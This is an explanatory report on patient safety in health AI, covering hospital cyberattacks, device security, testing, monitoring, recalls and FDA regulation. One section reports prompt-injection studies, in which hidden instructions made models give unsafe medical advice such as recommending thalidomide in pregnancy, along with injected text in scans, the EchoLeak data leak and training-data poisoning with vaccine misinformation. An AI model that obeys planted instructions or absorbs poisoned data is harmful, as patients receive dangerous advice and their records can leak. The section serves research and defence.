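- In October, Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, diverted critical patients and switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network. Its emergency room stayed open, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).
- In November, a Californian hospital shut down its own systems after an incident, and its pharmacy warned of delays to prescriptions (Topping (2026), in *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident*).
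- The same month, a New Hampshire hospital diverted ambulances and postponed elective care. A cyberattack is the suspected cause but not a confirmed one (Topping's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026)).
- In Guadeloupe, the university hospital postponed surgery and suspended some cancer treatments after suspected ransomware. Investigators are examining whether the hackers got in through an IT supplier, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*.

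Ransomware attacks can also strain neighbouring hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while ransomware disabled a nearby hospital group for a month in 2021. Compared with the four weeks before, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median waiting-room time rose from 21 to 31 minutes, patients leaving without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The study had no comparison group in another city, so some of the rise may have had other causes, but a doubling of strokes in a month is hard to explain except by patients being diverted from the attacked hospitals.

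An outage also disables the software described in earlier sections. A sepsis model that scores patients every 15 minutes stops receiving new data, and nurses may be out of practice at spotting sepsis without it. An outage can cause errors even after systems are restored. If staff never copy the paper results into the electronic record, a model that treats a missing blood test as a sign of health will underestimate the risk for patients tested during the outage.

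### Deaths linked to attacks

The Synnovis case provides the clearest official link between a cyberattack and a death. London's two most affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures. In June 2025 one of the trusts, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

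German prosecutors came to a different conclusion in an earlier case. In September 2020, ransomware had closed the emergency department at Düsseldorf's university hospital, so an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a ruptured or failing artery to Wuppertal, about 30 km away. Her treatment began roughly an hour late. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide, then dropped that part of the case because they believed she would probably have died anyway. They needed to show that the delay caused her death, while the London investigators had asked whether a delay contributed to one.

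Individual investigations will miss most such deaths, because patients who die after a delayed test result were often seriously ill already. Researchers can instead look for extra deaths across many attacks. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) used records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. They focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because ambulance diversion changes which patients arrive afterwards, and compared them with patients at hospitals that had not been attacked. About 3 in 100 patients died in hospital in normal times, compared with about 4 in 100 during an attack. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

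That estimate comes from a comparison rather than from individual medical records, so nobody can identify most of the victims. It would be wrong if attacked hospitals were already getting worse for other reasons. It also leaves out patients without Medicare and those whose ambulances went to other hospitals, so the true toll is more likely to be higher than lower.

### Connected devices

An attacker who altered a device's readings or doses could injure a patient directly. A false low glucose reading, for example, can lead a wearer to eat sugar and skip insulin. Faulty FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors created this risk, though no one had tampered with them. Security researchers have found weaknesses in several products that would allow such an attack, and the FDA has issued warnings or overseen recalls.

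| Device | Warning | What an attacker could do | Remedy | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott pacemakers (formerly St. Jude Medical) | 2017 | Change the pacing or drain the battery from nearby | Software update at a clinic | None |
| Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps | 2019 | Change insulin delivery from nearby | Replacement, because the pumps could not be updated | None confirmed |
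| Contec CMS8000 patient monitors | 2025 | Take control of the monitor remotely | Disconnection from the internet | None |

The Contec monitors, which display vital signs at the bedside, also sent patient data to an outside address once they were online. US officials called the flaw a back door, but the security company Claroty thought careless design was the more likely explanation.

So far, accidental faults have hurt far more people than security flaws have. Tandem reported 1,248 serious injuries from false blockage alarms in a single recall, while none of the three security flaws has caused a confirmed injury. But the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no one was hurt than it would be for a broken part, because low blood sugar from a tampered pump looks like low blood sugar from any other cause, and an older device may keep no log that would reveal an intruder.

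A security fix carries a risk of its own. Abbott's update covered about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and earlier updates had led to a complete loss of function in 0.003% of devices. If every patient had taken the update:

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14 pacemakers would have stopped working

Nobody was known to have used the flaw on a patient. For each patient, doctors had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of a failed update, which would be most dangerous for someone whose heart depends entirely on the pacemaker.

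### Hidden instructions to medical language models

Language models receive both instructions and data as text, which gives them a weakness that ordinary software does not have. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the model treats as a command. The text may come from the user or be hidden in a document, web page or image that the model reads.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested how far hidden instructions could change the medical advice that models give. Twelve simulated conversations between a patient and a model were run three times on each of three small commercial models, giving 108 conversations with a hidden instruction and 108 without. Some instructions promoted a product, such as red ginseng, in a way that suited the patient's complaint. Others supplied forged research in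 favour of a dangerous drug.

| Model | Unsafe advice with hidden instruction | Advice still unsafe two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without the instruction, the models gave the unsafe advice in 4 of 108 conversations. By the later turn, the patient had asked about safety, which should have given the model a chance to correct its advice.

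In October 2025 the researchers repeated the hardest case on three of the strongest models then available. The hidden instruction promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None recommended it without the instruction.

Five successes in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%, calculated by the same method that gave 3% for Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. Companies have also replaced all six models since, and the results may not hold for their successors. The scenario is a more serious limit. In the October test, the attacker already had malicious code running in the patient's browser and could have rewritten the answer on the screen regardless of the model's output. The study is better evidence that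 models follow planted instructions than that those instructions put patients in immediate danger.

Attackers need less access when they hide instructions in files. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* tested four models that read medical images and found that text in a scan could make all of them give harmful answers about it, even when the text was too faint for a person to notice.

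Attackers can also use hidden text to steal data. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that could let a crafted email expose confidential information without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. A hospital assistant that reads incoming referral letters and can search every patient's record would face the same kind of risk, and a successful attack would breach both confidentiality and integrity.

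### False training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Alber and colleagues (2025), at New York University, trained language models on text containing a small share of invented medical misinformation. Replacing one in every 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with false claims about vaccines increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not detect the corruption.

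Developers could check a model's answers rather than its scores. The same researchers compared each medical statement with a database of established medical relationships and caught 92% of the harmful passages, though about one flag in five was wrong. This method works for claims such as "drug A treats disease B", but less well for advice that is harmful because of what it leaves out.

Hospitals and companies often fine-tune a general model, giving it extra training of their own, and this gives an attacker a smaller and easier target. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) examines attacks through both fine-tuning and prompts. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an outsider corrupted a medical model this way and it then injured a patient. The lack of documented cases is not very reassuring, because the corrupted models look normal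 in testing.

### Keeping attackers out

Many of the large thefts took little skill. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes how hackers stole the records of more than 13 million people from Perry Johnson, a medical transcription company. They got in with one employee's login, and the company did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The files were unencrypted. Monitoring software recorded the intruders but was set up too badly to alert the security team, and the company learned of the theft from the hackers. It agreed to pay $300,000, about two cents per person, and will owe another $9.7 million if it fails to improve its security.

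The attackers who breached Change Healthcare used a login that lacked multi-factor authentication, the chief executive of its parent company told Congress. At Oracle Health, attackers used stolen credentials to access old servers that the company had not yet moved to its newer system.

Since some attackers will get in anyway, hospitals also try to limit how far they can go. They can put infusion pumps and monitors on a separate network, so that an infected computer in the billing office can't reach them. The separation is never complete, because a sepsis model needs vital signs from the bedside and test results from the laboratory, and an intruder could use any of these connections.

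Another method, least access, gives each person and program only the records they need. This may be the most useful protection for a language model. If an assistant drafting a letter can open only one patient's record, a hidden instruction to list everyone with HIV will fail even if the model follows it. Least access would not stop a hidden instruction from producing bad advice for that one patient. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* therefore recommends several layers of defence after a model goes into use. Lee and colleagues argue for blocking the planted text, because the altered advice is hard to tell from the model's normal output.

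### Updates that cannot wait

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people did alone. This helps manufacturers fix their products, but it also helps attackers exploit flaws before hospitals install the fixes. Hospitals are slow to install fixes because they can't restart a ventilator while a patient is using it, and because an update that works in the laboratory may break a device's link to the medical record.

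In a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 infusion pumps, one round of updates would take about 667 hours if each pump took 20 minutes to collect, update and check. Two rounds a year would occupy one technician for eight months. Six rounds would need two technicians all year, plus enough spare pumps to cover those out of use.

Digital signatures make software updates safer. Only the manufacturer can produce its signature, and the device refuses any software without it. This blocks an attacker's software but doesn't catch the manufacturer's own mistakes. Tandem's version 7.9, which misread trends around gaps in sensor data, would have passed the check.

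Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the devices' software components. The list lets a hospital quickly identify which of its devices contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. The requirement applies when a company seeks authorisation, so it does little to protect the older monitors and pumps that hospitals will keep using for years.

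### Working on paper

Every hospital needs a way to treat patients when a cyberattack shuts down its computers. Staff can't print a list of patients' drugs and allergies from a locked system, so hospitals have to prepare before an attack. Some regularly save these lists to a few computers that don't depend on the main network. A list that is four hours old will miss the newest prescriptions, but it will still show a known penicillin allergy.

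Staff also need to practise working on paper. A nurse who trained on electronic records may never have filled in a paper drug chart, and a handwritten order does not trigger a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. Drills can reveal gaps in the plan, such as the laboratory having no way to send an urgent result to a ward when the phones are also down. The San Diego figures suggest that neighbouring hospitals should take part, since they will receive the diverted ambulances. Researchers do not know how much drills reduce injuries, because they have measured the harm from attacks far more often than they have tested ways to limit it.

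## Testing and monitoring for safety

Developers can usually report a system's accuracy on old records long before anyone knows whether it injures patients. Finding out takes several stages of testing, and many products reach patients without completing every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers work out on paper how the system could injure someone | Causes nobody thought of |
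| Testing on past data | The software scores old records with known outcomes | Recent changes in patients, equipment or record-keeping |
| Silent running | The software scores current patients, but staff do not see the results | How staff respond |
| Limited use | A few wards or patients use it under close supervision | Rare injuries |
| Controlled trial | Researchers compare patients treated with and without it | Very rare injuries, and faults in later versions |
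| Monitoring | The hospital and manufacturer track performance and incidents | Errors that nobody notices |
| Withdrawal | The hospital switches the system off or returns to an earlier version | Harm to people who had come to depend on it |

### Hazard analysis of an insulin loop

Older methods of hazard analysis focus on parts that could break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, also covers accidents caused by harmful interactions between parts that are each working properly. When Tandem's iPhone app kept crashing, for example, the phone correctly restarted it, but the restarts drained the insulin pump's battery.

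*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for analyzing hazards, to three AI systems, including a Canadian insulin controller that learns doses by trial and error and a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies.

1. Name the harm and the conditions that lead to it. Here the harm is injury to the wearer, and the main hazards are too much insulin and too little, according to Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*.
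2. Draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The algorithm commands the pump, and the sensor sends it glucose readings. The wearer can override the algorithm, and the manufacturer can change it.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe: missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon.
4. Find the causes of each unsafe command and set a requirement that prevents it.

The table works through steps 3 and 4 for a hypothetical pump.

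| Fault | Example | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Glucose is high and rising, but the pump adds no insulin | The sensor reads too low | The app regularly asks for a finger-prick test and compares the two results |
| Given wrongly | The pump adds insulin while glucose is already falling | The software misread the trend across a gap in the data | The software waits for several new readings before it acts on a trend |
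| Given at the wrong time | A full mealtime dose arrives an hour late, on top of automatic corrections | The wearer forgot to enter the meal | The software asks when the meal was and subtracts insulin that is still acting |
| Stopped too soon | The pump suspends background insulin at night | A false blockage alarm | The pump checks again before it stops, and a second phone rings if nobody responds |

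Engineers can turn some of these requirements into a separate program that checks each command before the pump obeys it. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) gives rules of this kind. One of them forbids the controller to reduce insulin when all of these are true:

glucose > target, glucose rising, active insulin falling, active insulin < a set limit

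The rule refers only to glucose, active insulin and the command, so it can work with different dosing algorithms that do the same job. It would not catch a sensor that reads too low, because the program relies on the same readings as the algorithm.

The analysis can also cover the company by treating the release of an update as a command. That command was unsafe when Tandem released pump software that misread trends around gaps in sensor data. A suitable safeguard would be to replay recorded gaps through every new version before release.

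STPA does not estimate how often an accident will happen, and its results depend on what the analysts know. For the insulin case, Rismani met monthly for eight months with two researchers, one of whom had developed dosing algorithms of this type. The case studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but did not test whether it prevents injuries.

### The same method applied to privacy

In 2016 Shapiro adapted STPA to privacy under the name STPA-Priv. *Exploratory Study of the Privacy Extension for System Theoretic Process Analysis* (Mindermann, Riedel and colleagues, 2017) tried it on a planned phone game for children with diabetes. The child enters blood sugar values and the phone adds the time and place. The game would share some of the data with parents, doctors, other players, the device's manufacturer, a health insurer and urban planners looking for unhealthy places.

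STPA-Priv replaces accidents with "adverse consequences", such as an insurer learning a child's detailed blood sugar values. The analysts then looked for system states that would allow this. For example, the therapy summary might include the values, or the family might return the device to the insurer without deleting its data. Reversing each state gives a rule, for example that exported therapy information must not include detailed values.

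Next they looked for commands that could break the rules. Sending analytics data to the manufacturer is unsafe if the family doesn't know about it or if the data includes blood sugar readings. The cause could be a faulty filter or a privacy policy that nobody read. At the time, Flo's period-tracking app was sending its users' answers to Meta in much the same way.

The method found leaks that a check of the app's network traffic could miss, such as data left on a returned device, or other players guessing a child's health from the high score. But Mindermann and colleagues doubted whether STPA's four kinds of fault suit privacy. These faults seem to fit protective commands best, such as an instruction to wipe the device, which can be missing or come after the insurer already has it. The researchers also had to borrow a catalogue of privacy threats from another method, found little guidance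 on how to draw the diagram, and had not yet compared STPA-Priv with the alternatives.

### Past data and silent running

Most of the public evidence for FDA-cleared AI devices comes from existing records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices. Only 305 summaries stated whether the data was collected before or during the study, and 252 of those described studies that used only past data. Among summaries that gave the number of people or cases tested, the median was 300.

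A test of 300 people leaves a lot of uncertainty about the software's accuracy. If 30 of the 300 have a condition and the software flags 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The summaries for 660 of the devices did not describe the demographics of the people tested, so a hospital could not tell whether those people resembled its own patients.

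Silent running is also called a silent trial or shadow mode. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that this exposes the model to the real mix of cases and image quality, which old data may not capture. The guide also recommends testing deliberately difficult inputs before the next stage, such as scans that a metal implant has badly distorted.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported accuracy figures, but far fewer checked the software's outputs against the patients' actual condition. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Associate Professor McCradden, wants silent trials to become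 mandatory.

The patient's actual condition can be hard to establish. *The silent trial* tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys on ultrasound, and counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. But patients and surgeons differ over when surgery is needed, so the model could be marked wrong for correctly identifying a blocked kidney that was not operated on.

### Limited use and controlled trials

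Silent running cannot show how staff will react, so the hospital should next let a few of them see the outputs. It can then measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice, how long they take to check an output and how many outputs nobody deals with. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding beforehand which results would lead the hospital to restrict the system. Otherwise staff who have spent months installing it may find reasons not to restrict it.

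Only a controlled trial can show with much confidence whether a device improves patients' health. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 US-cleared devices to registered prospective trials and found that three devices had been tested for effects on patients' health. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices were linked to a trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices, six of 62 in neurology and none of 22 in anaesthesiology. The other 13 devices with trials were among the 88 from smaller specialties.

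The 34 trials were also limited. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, only nine reported results for any subgroup, and companies sponsored 32. In 28, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure of health. The paper describes all 34 as prospective, but its table classifies four as retrospective.

The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers took trial registrations from links on the FDA's summary pages and could easily have missed trials that began after clearance. Lin and colleagues, who used a different method and an earlier list, also found only three devices whose summaries reported patient outcomes.

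Some devices do not need a trial of this kind. Software that shortens a scan can reasonably be judged on image quality. A sepsis alarm, however, changes who gets treated and when, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether patients benefit. But trials are expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors tend to reward companies more for clearance than for proof of benefit.

### Safety cases

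A safety case brings the results of these tests together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a claim, an argument for why the claim is true, and evidence for each step of the argument. For a hypothetical insulin pump, it might begin like this:

- Claim: adults with type 1 diabetes can use version 5 overnight with an acceptably low risk of severe low glucose.
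- Argument: overdoses come mainly from false readings, misread trends and doses that add up. The design limits each of these, and an alarm wakes the wearer if a limit fails.
- Evidence: the hazard analysis, tests on recorded sensor gaps, time below 70 mg/dL in a trial, and a study of how many wearers woke up when the alarm sounded.

Setting out the argument makes gaps easier to see. If nobody has studied whether wearers wake up, the last step of the argument has no support. An average from a trial is weak evidence for the people most prone to low glucose, as the simulated pumps with missing readings showed. A new software version needs a new check, because the claim covers only version 5.

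Hospitals in England prepare safety cases under a National Health Service standard called DCB0160. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital service that ran its software in shadow mode and used the results to prepare its safety case. The people who write a safety case often want the system approved, so it helps to have an independent reviewer look for hazards they left out.

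### Local validation in small hospitals

A system that passed its tests at one hospital can fail at another, so hospitals need to test it on their own patients and workflow (local validation). Epic's sepsis model needed a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to catch the same share of cases. Of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, only 61% check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas check less often than well-resourced ones.

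Small hospitals face a problem that money alone cannot solve, because they have too few patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs this many patients with the condition:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62

If 4% of admitted patients develop the condition, the check requires about 1,550 admissions. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a week would reach that number in under two weeks, but one with 20 a week would need a year and a half. Checking a group that makes up a tenth of the smaller hospital's patients would take 15 years.

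*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes a three-site hospital network in which the two smaller sites had too few patients to meet the guidelines for adapting a model locally. A model from the large site ranked their patients only slightly less well, but its risk estimates were noticeably less accurate. Small hospitals could pool their results, but pooled results can hide a fault at a single hospital.

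### Monitoring for drift

After release, a hospital can check a model for drift by comparing the number of illnesses it predicts with the number that occur. Suppose the model flags 500 patients a month with an average predicted risk of 20%, so about 100 should fall ill. Chance alone would typically move that number by about √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 9. If only 70 fall ill, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Staff may have prevented some of the illness, so the hospital should investigate before adjusting the model.

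A hospital that flags 25 patients a month would expect five illnesses, typically varying by two. The same change would reduce that number to three or four, a drop that would look like chance. The hospital would need 20 months to collect as much data as the larger hospital collects in a month.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin hold the developer and the hospital jointly responsible for monitoring. The developer can compare many sites and knows when the software changed, while the hospital knows what happened to the patients, so each needs the other's information to monitor well. They recommend testing again after any material change. A 2026 analysis they cite found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received at least one new software version.

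### What recall counts measure

Researchers have counted both the number of AI devices recalled and the number of recall events. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. Lin and colleagues found 40 of 691. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found 162 recall events among 878 devices.

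| | Ren and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices authorised up to | August 2024 | July 2023 |
| Recalls counted up to | August 2024 | November 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 43 of 903 (4.8%) | 40 of 691 (5.8%) |

The difference in follow-up time probably explains much of the gap. Lin and colleagues followed every device for at least 15 months, whereas some devices in the larger study had been on the market for only days. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so many of the newest devices had not yet reached the age at which recalls tend to happen. There are many more recall events than devices because manufacturers can recall the same device repeatedly. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of their 40 devices, including 27 of a single device.

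None of these figures gives a rate of harm. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device rather than removing it, so a device may stay in use after a software fix. Some recalls in Lin and colleagues' list were for a missing warning on a label or for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One recall may affect 85 pumps and another more than 100,000. A dangerous error that nobody notices leads to no recall, and a company that looks hard for faults may have more recalls than a careless one.

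Many of the faults also have little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. They also estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher risk of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 16% decrease to a 252% increase, so this is weak evidence that better studies prevent recalls.

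### Adverse-event reports

The FDA's public database of device problems, MAUDE, collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers, hospitals and others. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied 943 reports linked to AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

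Those products may not be especially dangerous. The reports do not include how often people used each device, so 300 reports could come from ten million uses or ten thousand. The manufacturers may also have been unusually diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both an emergency alert failed to reach the right person.

It is also hard to tell what part the AI played. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart test gave a patient a false negative result, and the company traced the error to a human analyst. Basic details are often missing too. None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report.

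Investigators also need the software version, because a fault may exist in one version but not the next. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that existing records do not fully link software updates to the safety events that follow them.

Reports on individual patients can't capture some failures. If a model gives a healthy person an 80% chance of having a disease, the estimate may still be right, because one in five people given that estimate should be healthy. If it gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but no single patient's case shows this. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes in their training data and in where hospitals use the device.

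The table fills in the incident report that Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose, using a hypothetical missed case of sepsis.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Sepsis score, version 2.3, installed on 4 March |
| Intended use and setting | Adult inpatients; surgical ward |
| State of the input | No blood count for 26 hours |
| Output and uncertainty | Score of 22, below the cut-off of 30; no warning about missing data |
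| Staff response | Nurse relied on the lack of an alert |
| Effect on care | Antibiotics started five hours late |
| Severity | Intensive care for three days, then recovery |
| Patient group | Woman aged 84 |
| Correction | Software now displays "no score" when blood counts are old |
| Recurrence | Third similar case since the update |
| Number of uses | 9,400 patients scored since the update |

With these entries, investigators could see that the update might be the cause and could calculate a reported rate of three in 9,400. The true rate could be higher if staff missed other cases.

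### Withdrawal

A hospital that finds a serious fault can switch the system off, return to an earlier version, or limit it to patients for whom it still works. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose setting the triggers for these steps in advance, such as a serious injury, a repeated incident or an error rate above a local limit. A hospital can then keep the system running silently to see whether a repair has worked.

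Switching off an AI system also carries risks, as hospital outages and stopped insulin pumps show. A withdrawal plan therefore has to cover what will replace the system, who will run the replacement and how to tell everyone affected. Researchers have rarely studied what happens to patients when a hospital removes an AI system.

### Do governance programmes reduce harm?

A hospital governance programme assigns responsibility for these steps. Typically, a committee approves each system, names a person responsible for it, reviews incidents and decides when to stop using it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review by Wang, Freeman and Magrabi that identified 77 governance frameworks for healthcare organisations. Many were hard to apply or lacked comprehensive oversight, and the reviewers called for research on whether governance works. A separate review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance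 in Health Systems*, examined 19 frameworks and found that most do not reflect how governance works in real organisations.

There is still little evidence that these programmes reduce harm to patients. They may do so, since their separate steps address known causes of error, but a hospital cannot assume that a committee has made its patients safer.

Incident reports are a poor way to judge whether a safety programme reduces AI errors, because a good programme encourages staff to report more. Suppose AI systems cause 20 errors a year at a hospital and staff report four. After the hospital starts a programme, there are 15 errors a year and staff report ten. Reported errors have more than doubled, although actual errors have fallen by a quarter. A hospital group could measure the effect better by starting the programme at randomly chosen sites first and having reviewers look for errors in a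 random sample of patient records at every site.

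## Regulation of the systems and the data

Medical device law governs health AI products, and privacy law governs who may collect, use and share the data. In the United States, whether device law applies depends mainly on what the maker claims the product is for, and whether the main health privacy law applies depends on who holds the data. A health AI product can therefore fall outside both laws.

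| Case | US device law | US health privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital sepsis score | A device in the FDA's view, though hospitals have used one without authorisation | Applies, because a hospital holds the records |
| Wellness wearable | Exempt if the maker makes only wellness claims and the risk is low | Usually does not apply |
| General chatbot given medical records | Depends on the maker's claims | Stops applying once the patient passes the records on |

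### When software is a medical device in the United States

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis of its advice. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

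The FDA's 2022 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device. A nurse with minutes to act can hardly review the 66 inputs behind a score from Epic's sepsis model. Epic nevertheless supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. Prenosis obtained authorisation for a rival product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on decision support software. The agency had expected such software to give professionals a list of options. The software may now give a single recommendation if only one option makes clinical sense and the professional can review the reasons for it.

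The FDA relaxed its wellness guidance at the same time. A wearable may now display estimates of blood pressure or glucose from a non-invasive sensor if the maker markets it for wellness and makes no claims about disease. The FDA expects makers to validate these estimates but does not check them before sale. As a result, a more specific output can face less scrutiny. A fitness band that displays a blood pressure reading may need no clearance, although Apple needed clearance for a high blood pressure warning that never displays a reading.

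How a general chatbot is regulated depends largely on how its maker describes it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, although users can ask about their own test results and symptoms.

### Clearance and pre-approved updates

Most authorised AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service. This route requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That is quicker than proving safety and benefit independently, but a weak comparison device can lower the standard for later devices compared with it.

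Makers update their software after clearance, and filing a new application for every change would be slow. A maker can therefore ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely risks and benefits. For example, the maker of a sepsis device might get approval to retrain it on each hospital's records as long as sensitivity stays above 80% and false alarms do not rise. The maker could not use the plan to release a retrained version that failed either test, or to make a change the plan did not mention, such as extending use to children.

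The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These plans suit models that the maker controls, but a product built on another company's language model can change when that company updates the model, perhaps without notice.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

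On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA describes it as an early request for comments that changes no policy, and the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA's discussion paper sorts each software function on two scales, how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale resembles the AMA's scale of autonomy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples, four of which show how the scales combine.

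| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice alone can therefore count as high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a function's risk level. The FDA would judge a long conversation as a whole, because a chatbot that starts with general information may end by telling the user what to do. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily would also count as an error.

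Before release, the maker would test the finished product on ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, resisting prompt injection, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five ways to do this: using past patient data, running the product silently, having actors play patients, having clinicians review real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and not every product would need a prospective study.

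The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a system is released in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted, while a study before release tests one version of the system at one point in time.

Monitoring has a cost that this argument leaves out, because some patients receive the bad advice before anyone finds it. Suppose a chatbot holds 100,000 health conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review a random 500 a week, the chance that they see at least one dangerous answer in a given week is:

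1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> = 0.39

Monitoring after release would find the first dangerous error after about two and a half weeks on average, when some 250 people had received dangerous advice. A test of 3,000 cases before release would have had a 95% chance of finding one. The case for monitoring is stronger for rarer errors, because no affordable test before release is large enough to find them reliably. Accepting less testing before release in return for monitoring afterwards therefore makes most sense where single errors do little harm and the maker can correct them quickly.

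Covington points out that the paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence is needed for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III. For products built on another company's model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file a confidential description of the model's training data, its known failures and the plans for notifying customers of updates, but developers may see little reason to do so.

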